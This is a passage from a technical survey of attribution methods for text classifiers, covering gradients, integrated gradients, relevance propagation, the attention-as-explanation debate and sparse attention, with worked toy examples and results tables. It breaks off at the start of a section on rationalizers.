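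One way to remove a word is to set its vector to zero, which changes the vector by −eᵢ. Using this as δ gives an approximation to leave-one-out:

LOO(i) = s(x) − s(x with eᵢ set to zero) ≈ gᵢ · eᵢ

Input reduction can use this shortcut to avoid a separate model call for every word. The approximation is exact if the score is a linear function of the word's vector. Otherwise it can be far off, because deleting a word is not a small change.

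The product gᵢ · eᵢ is called input × gradient. Gradient saliency is cruder and uses only the size of the gradient, ‖gᵢ‖. Since |gᵢ · eᵢ| cannot exceed ‖gᵢ‖ ‖eᵢ‖, a small gradient means a small estimated effect for any word vector of ordinary length, but a large gradient does not guarantee a large effect. For example, if two words both have the vector (1, 1) and their gradients are (3, −3) and (1, 1), saliency ranks the first word higher, at 4.2 against 1.4. Input × gradient gives the first word 0, because 3 and −3 cancel, and the second word 2.

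Researchers also differ in how they combine the numbers for one word into a score. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) sums the squared entries of the gradient, so no score is negative. Treviso and Martins use the absolute value of input × gradient. Both methods discard the sign, so the rationale can include a word that counted against the prediction.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied gradient saliency, a method from computer vision, to film-review sentences. In "I hate the movie", all three of their recurrent networks had the largest gradients at "hate". The method failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For the simplest network, only the second clause had high saliency. Yet this network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative and confidently classified the second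 clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have decided the label despite its low saliency. In later work on erasure, Li and colleagues objected that first derivatives treat the score as a linear combination of the inputs, which they considered too strong an assumption.

### Gradients on the two toy reviews

To take gradients of the toy classifiers, we let each word's value vary continuously between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Review A, "superb cast great film", has the score min(1, superb + great). With both words present, the sum is 2, so a small change in either word leaves the score at its cap of 1. The gradients for "superb" and "great" are therefore 0, the same as for "cast" and "film". Gradients miss redundant words just as leave-one-out does.

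For Review B, "not bad", let n and b stand for "not" and "bad". The formula

s = 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.8nb

matches the classifier's score on all four versions of the text. The gradient for "not" is −0.1 + 0.8b, which is 0.7 when "bad" is present. The gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8n, or 0.4. These are exactly the leave-one-out scores, because the formula is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. Input × gradient gives the same numbers for both reviews, since every word present has the value 1.

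### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces a method designed for cases like Review A. Its simplest example is a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x, the only input, is responsible for the whole output.

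Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its vector.

The baseline for Review A is the empty text. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the review, "superb" and "great" each have the value α, so their sum is 2α. The score rises until α reaches one half, with a gradient of 1 for each of these two words, and is flat after that. Their average gradient is 0.5, so "superb" and "great" each get 0.5, and "cast" and "film" get 0.

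In Review B, the gradient for "not" along the line is −0.1 + 0.8α, which averages 0.3. The gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8α, which averages 0. These averages equal the Shapley values. As with the Shapley value, the 0 for "bad" results from two effects that cancel, because the word lowers the score in the first half of the line and raises it in the second.

The scores in both reviews add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the full text and on the baseline, a property called completeness. Integrated gradients also gives identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their layers differ. Integrating the gradients along any other path from the baseline to the input would preserve both properties. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two input features with the same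 role and the same values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. For example, if a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it limits the output at every point on the path. Shapley values give each input a credit of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer.

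In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Sundararajan et al. found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking that the scores add up. With 20 steps, "superb" and "great" get about 0.45 each, which is about 0.1 short of the correct total, so more steps are needed. Sarpong and Commey point out that input × gradient is the one-step version with a baseline of zero.

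### Inputs between real texts

Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for every word, although no text produces this input. They justify this by noting that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit for a word that does not matter. They also recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero, because otherwise the word scores explain only part of the output. In Review B the empty text scores 0.5, so integrated gradients divides only the remaining 0.3 among the words.

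Gradients also depend on how the classifier behaves between real texts, so two classifiers that give every text the same score can have different gradient explanations. Suppose we replace nb with n²b in the formula for Review B. All four versions of the text keep the same scores, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But the gradient for "not" rises from 0.7 to 1.5, which is more than a probability can change. Integrated gradients now gives 0.43 to "not" and −0.13 to "bad", instead of 0.3 and 0. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values based on deleting words do not change, because they use only the classifier's output on actual texts.

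Integrated gradients can still expose useful facts about a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that reads a question and predicts the type of answer, such as a number, a date or yes/no. The scores picked out sensible phrases, such as "how many" for numbers, but also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

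Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Each neuron k has a relevance Rₖ, which it divides among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to what each contributed:

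R(i ← k) = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to neuron k. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the amounts it receives. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output score. Bach and colleagues warn that this conservation rule alone does not make an explanation meaningful, because it permits a scheme in which every input appears to support the prediction, even when some count against it.

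*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. The network detects short word patterns and keeps only the strongest match for each, so the position of that match receives all of the pattern's relevance. A word's score is the sum of the relevances of the numbers in its vector, and it can be positive or negative.

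For Review A, suppose that a single neuron adds up "superb" and "great" and caps the result at 1. Each word contributes 1 to a total of 2, so each receives half of the output, or 0.5. The same classifier can also be built as 1 − ReLU(1 − superb − great). This network has constant terms, and Arras and colleagues use a rule that divides such terms equally among a neuron's inputs. "Superb" and "great" then get 0.75 each, while "cast" and "film" get −0.25 each, although neither affects the score.

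So the explanation depends on how the network is implemented as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with another pair of equivalent networks. Sarpong and Commey list the method as independent of the implementation under its standard rules, but these counterexamples show that it isn't always.

For Review B, we can replace nb with ReLU(n + b − 1), which is also 1 only when both words are present. The same rule for constants then gives 0.55 to "not" and 0.25 to "bad". These add up to the full score of 0.8, which includes the 0.5 the classifier gives to the empty text.

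| Method | "superb", "great" | "not", "bad" | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.4 | Nothing in particular |
| Gradient, input × gradient | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.4 | Nothing in particular |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0 | Score minus the score of the empty text |
| Relevance propagation (capped neuron for A, ReLU network for B) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.25 | Score |

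All of these methods rank "not" above "bad", so keeping only the top word again gives a rationale that the classifier labels negative. A wrapper would detect this because it runs the classifier on the shortened text, which a filter never does.

On real documents, different methods select increasingly different words as k, the number of words selected, grows. Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation with squared gradients on 1,165 newsgroup posts. The table shows how often the two methods chose the same top words.

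| Words kept | Convolutional network | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 1.6% |

The low agreement for the linear model is striking because a linear model has no flat regions or interactions to distort the gradient. The two methods differ because squared gradients don't reflect the sign of a word's weight or how strongly the word is present in the document, while relevance propagation reflects both. Part of the disagreement for the neural network probably has the same cause. Sarpong and Commey note that in ReLU networks without constant terms, one common form of relevance propagation gives the same result as input × gradient.

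### Top-k attention

An attention layer first gives each position in the document a raw score uᵢ. Softmax then turns the raw scores into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Attention weights are computed with exponentials, which are always positive, so every word gets some weight. If the raw scores for "superb cast great film" are 3, 0, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.81, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.04. The top two words, "superb" and "great", have 92% of the weight, but "cast" and "film" still contributed the other 8% to the calculation. Top-k attention counts as a filter because the network doesn't determine how many words to keep.

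In most networks, attention weights apply to hidden states rather than words. A bidirectional LSTM turns each word into a hidden state that can include information from the whole sentence, and the attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states. A high weight at "bad" in "not bad" could mean that the network used "bad", or that it used a state in which "not" had already reversed the meaning.

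### The debate over attention as explanation

By 2019, many papers presented attention weights as showing how a model reasons. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. They argued that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

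They compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They used a bidirectional LSTM and, for comparison, a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Each cell in the table gives the average τ for documents predicted negative, then for those predicted positive.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, separate words |
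|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The correlations were much higher when the encoder kept the words separate, which suggests that mixing in the LSTM is a large part of the problem. Gradients and leave-one-out also correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they took the gradients, so the gradients left out any influence a word has by changing those weights. Leave-one-out includes this influence and gave similar results.

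Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights at random, and they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly the same. One negative review ends with a complaint about "a waste of time", and the original attention focused on "waste". The search found weights that focused on "was" instead, and the positive score stayed at 0.01. Random shuffling changed this score by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

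In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero and observed how the predictions changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better than the weights did. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with the same parameters for every document, whereas Jain and Wallace picked weights separately for each one. Their experiment therefore does not show that any actual model would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.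 Review A supports this point, since either "superb" or "great" was enough on its own.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, fell by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Changing the attention weights has little effect when a classifier barely needs attention, so they dropped both datasets.

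They also trained the model eight times with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights were quite stable on SST, but on the diabetes dataset they varied a lot for negative examples. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found on that dataset less surprising.

To make a fairer adversary, they trained a whole network to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. Its attention weights differed less from the originals than the weights found separately for each document. They then tested whether the weights were useful to a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows F1 scores, and the last four columns are for the simpler model.

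| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Equal weights | Its own learned weights | LSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

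The simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse than the LSTM's on three datasets but equally well on anemia. These results are good evidence that attention finds words informative about the label, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because a word can help the simple model without being one the LSTM relied on.

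*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and inference, but the training did not produce different attention weights. Jain and Wallace's random shuffling also changed predictions more on a question-answering dataset. Attention may be harder to replace when the answer is in one place in the text than when many words express the same sentiment.

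In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that saliency methods are better suited than attention to finding the input words that mattered most to a prediction, because they follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention describes one step of it. Sundararajan and colleagues had made a similar point in 2017, noting that a word can influence an LSTM through the network's memory and recurrent state as well as through attention. This is a convincing case against raw attention, but it does not make saliency reliable, because a gradient that follows the whole computation can still be zero for both important words in Review A.

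### Combined methods for language models

The 2019 experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer. A modern language model has many layers, each with several attention heads that have their own weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a word's "attention weight" is no longer a single number. One can average the weights across heads, use only the last layer, or apply attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how information flows from the input to the output. Attention weights alone still leave out how much information each word supplies and what the feed-forward layers do with it.

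Recent methods therefore combine attention with gradients or relevance propagation. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduced Grad-ELLM, which gives word i the following score in one layer:

Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ꜀ w꜀ λᵢ vᵢ꜀ )

The value vector vᵢ holds the information that attention takes from word i, and λᵢ measures how strongly the model attends to that word. The gradient w꜀ measures how much the output depends on channel c, one number in the attention layer's result. A word therefore scores highly only if the model attends to it and the information it supplies raises the output. Grad-ELLM calculates λᵢ without softmax, because softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few words. The final ReLU sets the scores of words that lower the output to zero, so a reader cannot tell them apart from irrelevant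 words.

In one negative film review, Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to pick out isolated words such as "positive". It had the best average on a version of comprehensiveness for both language models tested, but on one model it led the next method by only 0.520 to 0.517, and on the other its lead came from a single dataset, BoolQ. Without BoolQ, three other methods would have been ahead on that model. No method was clearly best on the matching version of sufficiency. Huang and Chan also ran integrated gradients with only 16 steps, fewer than its inventors recommend.

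*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead sends a vector backwards through the model. It starts with the target word's vector in the model's output layer and works back to a vector tᵢ at the position of each input word. The score of word i is eᵢ · tᵢ, which has the same form as input × gradient but with tᵢ in place of the gradient. At each attention head, half of the signal follows the information that the head copies from other words, and half follows the calculation that determines where the head attends. The method splits the signal similarly in the feed-forward layers and borrows its treatment of softmax from relevance propagation.

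They tested it by setting word vectors to zero, which raises the usual concern about unfamiliar inputs. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, they took the model's average confidence when keeping only the top words and subtracted its average confidence after removing those words. The difference was 30.2 points for their method, 11.9 for attention in the last layer and 1.7 for input × gradient. DePass, a 2025 method that follows each word's contribution forward through the model, scored −15.8, below random selection at 1.5.

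On a reading comprehension dataset, however, averaging the attention weights scored 72.4, close to the new method's 74.8. Jantsch and colleagues explain that the answer there depends on one short passage, while sentiment in a film review is spread over many words. This fits the earlier finding that alternative attention weights were hard to find for question answering. Their method explains the target word's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, so it misses words that help a label only by lowering the scores of other labels.

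### How these scores differ from classical filters

Unlike mutual information and other classical filters, gradients, relevance scores and attention weights depend on the predictor and change if someone retrains the network. They can therefore provide information about a particular model. When Arras and colleagues applied relevance propagation to their linear model, "nicho" was among the twenty most relevant words for the topic of space. This name occurred in nine training documents, all about space. PMI, which only describes the data, would also rank such a name highly, but the relevance score shows that the trained model relied on it.

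The convolutional network scored "weightlessness" as relevant to space, although the word never occurred in the training documents. It could do so because the word's pretrained vector resembles those of related words. A filter based on counts cannot score a word that is missing from the training documents.

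## Does sparse attention point to the words a classifier relies on?

Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can set some weights to exactly zero. Treviso and Martins proposed using the words with non-zero weights as the explanation. The weights usually apply to hidden states rather than words, so whether a zero means that the classifier ignored a word depends on the rest of the network.

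### Sparsemax

The probability simplex is the set of all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. For three words, it is a triangle. One word has all the weight at each corner, and one word has zero weight along each edge.

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced a function that projects the raw scores z onto the simplex, meaning that it returns the closest point:

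sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that minimises ‖p − z‖²

The closest point is often on an edge or at a corner, and some weights are then exactly zero. The solution has the form

pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to 1. To find it:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the kth score) is greater than the sum of the top k scores.
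3. Set τ to the sum of the top k scores minus 1, divided by k.

If three words have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the condition holds for k = 1 (2 > 1) and k = 2 (2.6 > 1.8) but fails for k = 3 (1.3 < 1.9). So τ = (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

Deleting the third word would leave the other two weights at 0.6 and 0.4, because a score below the threshold does not affect the threshold's value. With softmax, the first two weights would rise from 0.45 and 0.37 to 0.55 and 0.45.

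### The entmax family

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, showed that softmax and sparsemax belong to one family, which they called α-entmax:

α-entmax(z) = the p in the simplex that maximises p · z + Hα(p)

Hα(p) = Σ (pⱼ − pⱼ^α) / (α(α − 1))

The first term favours putting all the weight on the highest score, and the entropy Hα favours spreading it out. As α approaches 1, Hα becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy and the result is softmax. At α = 2 the result is sparsemax. For any α above 1, the solution is

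pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The usual choice between the two is α = 1.5, for which Peters and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm. This mapping halves each score, subtracts τ and squares any positive result. In the example, the halved scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, and τ is about −0.227.

| Raw score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
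| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 |

1.5-entmax can also produce zeros, but here the third score would have to drop to about −0.51. With two words, sparsemax gives the lower-scoring word a zero if the scores differ by at least 1, and 1.5-entmax does so if they differ by at least 2.

### The case for calling it an embedded method

Treviso and Martins compare sparse attention to ℓ1 regularisation, and the formulas support the comparison. Sparsemax subtracts τ from each score and sets any negative result to zero, much as the lasso shrinks each weight by λ. One difference is that the designer fixes λ for the whole model, while the network calculates a new τ for every document.

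The zeros are part of the classifier's computation, because a hidden state with zero weight adds nothing to the average that the attention layer passes on. Training needs no special technique, since sparsemax is differentiable except where a word enters or leaves the selected set. If the set has m words, slightly raising one word's score raises its weight by 1 − 1/m of the increase and lowers the weight of each other selected word by 1/m of the increase. The scores of unselected words have zero gradient, so a document provides no direct training signal about whether the scores of its unselected words should be higher.

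Treviso and Martins trained recurrent classifiers with sparse attention whose accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the softmax version's on four text classification datasets, and slightly higher on SNLI. Sparse attention can reduce accuracy more on other tasks. When Peters and colleagues trained models to inflect words, replacing softmax attention with sparsemax lowered accuracy from 93.15% to 90.98% in the setting with the most training data, but only by about 0.3 points if the output layer was sparse too.

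Nobody has to choose k, because the number of non-zero weights varies by document. The table shows the average number of words selected.

| Dataset | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 4.65 | 2.59 |
| AG News (news topics) | 5.65 | 4.14 |
| SNLI (premise only) | 12.96 | 8.27 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 28.23 | 12.94 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 60.61 | 23.86 |

The designer still influences the explanation's length through α, and 61 words is long. The length also depends on the scale of the raw scores. If we halve the three scores in the example, sparsemax selects all three words, with weights of 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07. If we instead multiply the original scores by five, it selects only the first word. The network learns this scale while training to predict labels, and that objective doesn't reward short explanations.

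### A zero for a hidden state

Sparse attention can give zero weight to a word the classifier relies on, as in Review B, "not bad". Suppose a recurrent network processes the review from left to right, so that its hidden state at "bad" represents the whole phrase. If the raw attention scores are 0 for "not" and 2 for "bad", sparsemax gives them weights of 0 and 1. The classifier can still give the review its positive score of 0.8, because the state at "bad" includes the negation. The explanation, however, is only the word "bad", even though deleting "not" would lower the score to 0.1.

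The zero attention weight at "not" means that the classifier did not use the hidden state at that position, but it may still have used the word. Treviso and Martins applied sparse attention to the hidden states of recurrent networks, so their argument that the explanation is more faithful "by construction" holds for the selected states but not necessarily for the words at those positions.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how serious the problem is in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a two-layer Transformer with one attention head on IMDB reviews, SST sentences and 20 Newsgroups posts. They computed attention with softmax, sparsemax and sparsegen, a variant of sparsemax with an adjustable setting λ (unrelated to the lasso's λ). In its simplest form, sparsegen divides the raw scores by 1 − λ, then applies sparsemax, so a larger λ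 gives sparser attention. In the example above, λ = −1 selects all three words and λ = 0.8 selects one.

They first asked how many words influence each hidden state. For each state, they took the gradient of its length (the norm of the vector) with respect to every word's vector, and converted the sizes of these gradients into shares gⱼ that add up to 1. They then calculated

normalised entropy = −Σ gⱼ log gⱼ / log n

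where n is the number of words. The result is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same amount.

| Model | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 100-word text, an entropy of 0.7 corresponds to about 25 words sharing the influence equally. The link between a hidden state and the word at its position is therefore weak, with or without sparse attention. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may encourage more mixing, but this table does not support that, since the entropy is lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons.

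Another experiment indicates that networks can move information between positions. Changing the LSTM's attention on IMDB as much as possible, with its other parameters fixed, reduced accuracy from about 90% to 76%. When a whole new network was trained to attend to different positions, accuracy stayed at 90%. The new network had presumably learned to store the useful information in the states it attended to.

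### Sparsity and word importance

Meister and colleagues then repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison between attention weights and gradients, using Kendall's rank correlation. They compared the importance of both hidden states and words. Each cell gives the correlation under softmax, then under sparsemax.

| Model and dataset | Attention and hidden states | Attention and words |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.77, 0.98 | 0.36, 0.31 |
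| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78, 0.98 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.80, 0.97 | 0.25, 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76, 0.92 | 0.67, 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.54, 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.72, 0.67 |

Sparse attention is a very good guide to which of the LSTM's hidden states matter, but a much poorer one to which words do. On IMDB, its correlation with word importance also fell as λ increased, which the researchers took as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful. Results on the other datasets are less clear. With leave-one-out scores in place of gradients, sparsemax had the lower correlation in three of six comparisons and the higher in the other three.

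Part of the fall on IMDB may come from how the correlation handles ties. Suppose a 100-word review has ten words with non-zero attention, and the other 90 are tied at zero while their gradients all differ. Even if the ten selected words were the ten most important, in the right order, the version of Kendall's correlation that Meister and colleagues used could not exceed 0.44. The maximum falls further as attention gets sparser. The correlation with hidden states doesn't have this problem, because a state with zero weight usually has a gradient of zero too. A low correlation with word importance is therefore weaker evidence against sparse attention than it seems. Meister and colleagues also say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth.

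In their last test, Meister and colleagues examined whether sparse attention concentrates importance on fewer words. They correlated the entropy of the words' importance for the prediction with λ, which is larger when attention is sparser. All six correlations were negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. They interpret this as meaning that entropy increases with sparsity, but a negative correlation means that it decreases. The version published in the ACL conference proceedings has the same signs and interpretation. If the signs are right, importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser, which counts in favour of sparse attention.

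A correlation does not show how large the decrease was, and they report that the entropy stayed high at every setting. Their main conclusion that sparse attention did not reveal a small set of words that determined the prediction therefore still holds. The further claim that sparsity spreads importance over more words does not follow from their results.

The preprint acknowledges that Treviso and Martins had found sparse attention useful for communicating predictions to a reader. The two results are compatible because a word can help a reader guess the label even if the classifier got most of its information from the surrounding words. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports experiments in which encouraging sparsity made the attention of recurrent networks more plausible to people, but whether attention fell on plausible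 words at all depended crucially on the layer that mixes the words.

### Which zeros exclude a word

A zero attention weight excludes a word completely if each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position and the word cannot affect the output in any other way. The second condition fails if, for example, the network calculates its attention scores from a summary of the whole document. In other cases, what a zero weight excludes depends on how the type of network passes information between positions.

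| Network below the attention layer | Words that affect the state at position i | What excludes word i |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each word separately | Word i | A zero at position i |
| One convolution, three words wide | Word i and its two neighbours | Zeros at position i and both neighbouring positions |
| LSTM reading left to right | Word i and all earlier words | Zeros at position i and every later position |
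| Bidirectional LSTM, or Transformer with softmax attention | All words | No pattern of zeros |
| Transformer with sparsemax or entmax in every layer | Words linked to position i by a chain of non-zero weights | No such chain from word i to any state that the classifier uses |

The first case is useful because deleting all but the selected words changes neither the weights nor the prediction, so the sufficiency of the explanation is exactly zero. But the classifier loses some accuracy, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with the LSTM showed.

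Comprehensiveness has no such guarantee. In the earlier attention example, the words of Review A, "superb cast great film", had raw scores of 3, 0, 1 and 0, so sparsemax gives "superb" all the weight. If we delete "superb", sparsemax gives all the weight to "great", and the prediction is still positive. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is therefore poor, even though the zero for "great" is accurate for the full review.

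### A test without mixing

In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) tested sparse attention on a task where it is known which part of the input determines the label, and where the network processes each part separately. The inputs were mosaics of nine small images instead of text. One image showed a car, a plane or a bird, which determined the label, and the other eight showed other things. One network scored each image, and a second predicted the label from the weighted average of all nine.

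Replacing softmax with sparsemax raised the share of mosaics in which the relevant image got the highest score from 79.8% to 91.4%, while label accuracy hardly changed (95.0% with softmax, 95.8% with sparsemax). But when the network averaged the output of a later layer instead of the images themselves, sparsemax did no better than softmax (85.5% against 86.2%), and it gave no clear benefit on a synthetic dataset either.

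Pandey and colleagues also show how a model can be accurate while attending to the wrong part of the input. In one example with three labels, the first network learned to score the relevant part above the background for two of the labels, but below it for the third. The second network could infer the third label from being given the background, so accuracy was 100% although attention was right only about 67% of the time. Preventing words from mixing makes the zeros accurate, but it does not ensure that the selected part determines the correct label.

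### Sparse attention throughout a language model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues tested whether sparsity makes language models easier to understand. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a gate on every attention edge, a connection from one token to another within an attention head. Each gate is either open or closed, and a closed gate sets the edge's weight to zero. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a fixed limit. Much other recent work on sparse attention has different aims. For example, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses entmax to help models handle long inputs.

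Only 0.22% of the edges stayed active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo, while error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest group of components that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On a letter-copying task, that group had 9 attention heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed between 5.4 and 97 times fewer edges.

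This addresses part of the mixing problem, because it makes attention sparse in every layer and lets a researcher trace how information moves between tokens. But a small share of active edges can still involve many words. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so if only 0.22% of edges are active, a text of 64 tokens still has several hundred, which could be enough to connect every word to the output. Draye and colleagues measured how many heads and edges the model needs for a task, but did not test whether the active edges identify the input words that matter most. They also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

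Their gates also exclude a token less completely than sparsemax does. The model calculates softmax over all the tokens before it applies the gates, so a token whose gate is closed still lowers the weights of the others. With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, closing the third gate gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0, whereas deleting the third token gives 0.55 and 0.45.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. Like counterfactual training, fine-tuning produces a different model, which may predict almost the same words through different connections.

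*Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing the selected words. It scores tokens with a sparse model and checks the scores by deleting tokens on PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical questions. Deleting the model's top-ranked tokens caused a drop of 0.328, compared with 0.006 for its bottom-ranked ones. This large gap is good evidence that the sparse model's scores reflect what it uses. For DistilBERT, deleting the tokens ranked highest by its ordinary attention caused a drop of 0.290. That result is harder to compare with the sparse model's because the two sets of scores explain different classifiers, and one classifier may be more sensitive to missing words.

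## How do classifiers that must choose their words before predicting work?

A rationalizer consists of a selector network, which chooses the words to keep, and a predictor network, which classifies the text using only those words. Removing the other words before classification avoids a problem with sparse attention, where a word with zero weight can still affect the prediction because most networks mix information across words before computing the weights. Selection is part of the model's computation, so rationalizers are an embedded method.

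### The selector and the predictor

Lei and colleagues introduced this design. Their selector reads the whole document and gives each word a probability of being kept. It then draws a 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) for each word from a Bernoulli distribution with that probability, and these values form the mask z. One version of the selector decides on each word independently, and a recurrent version takes its earlier choices into account, which helps it select phrases.

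Training uses no human rationales. The two networks learn together from labelled documents by minimising the average, over possible masks, of

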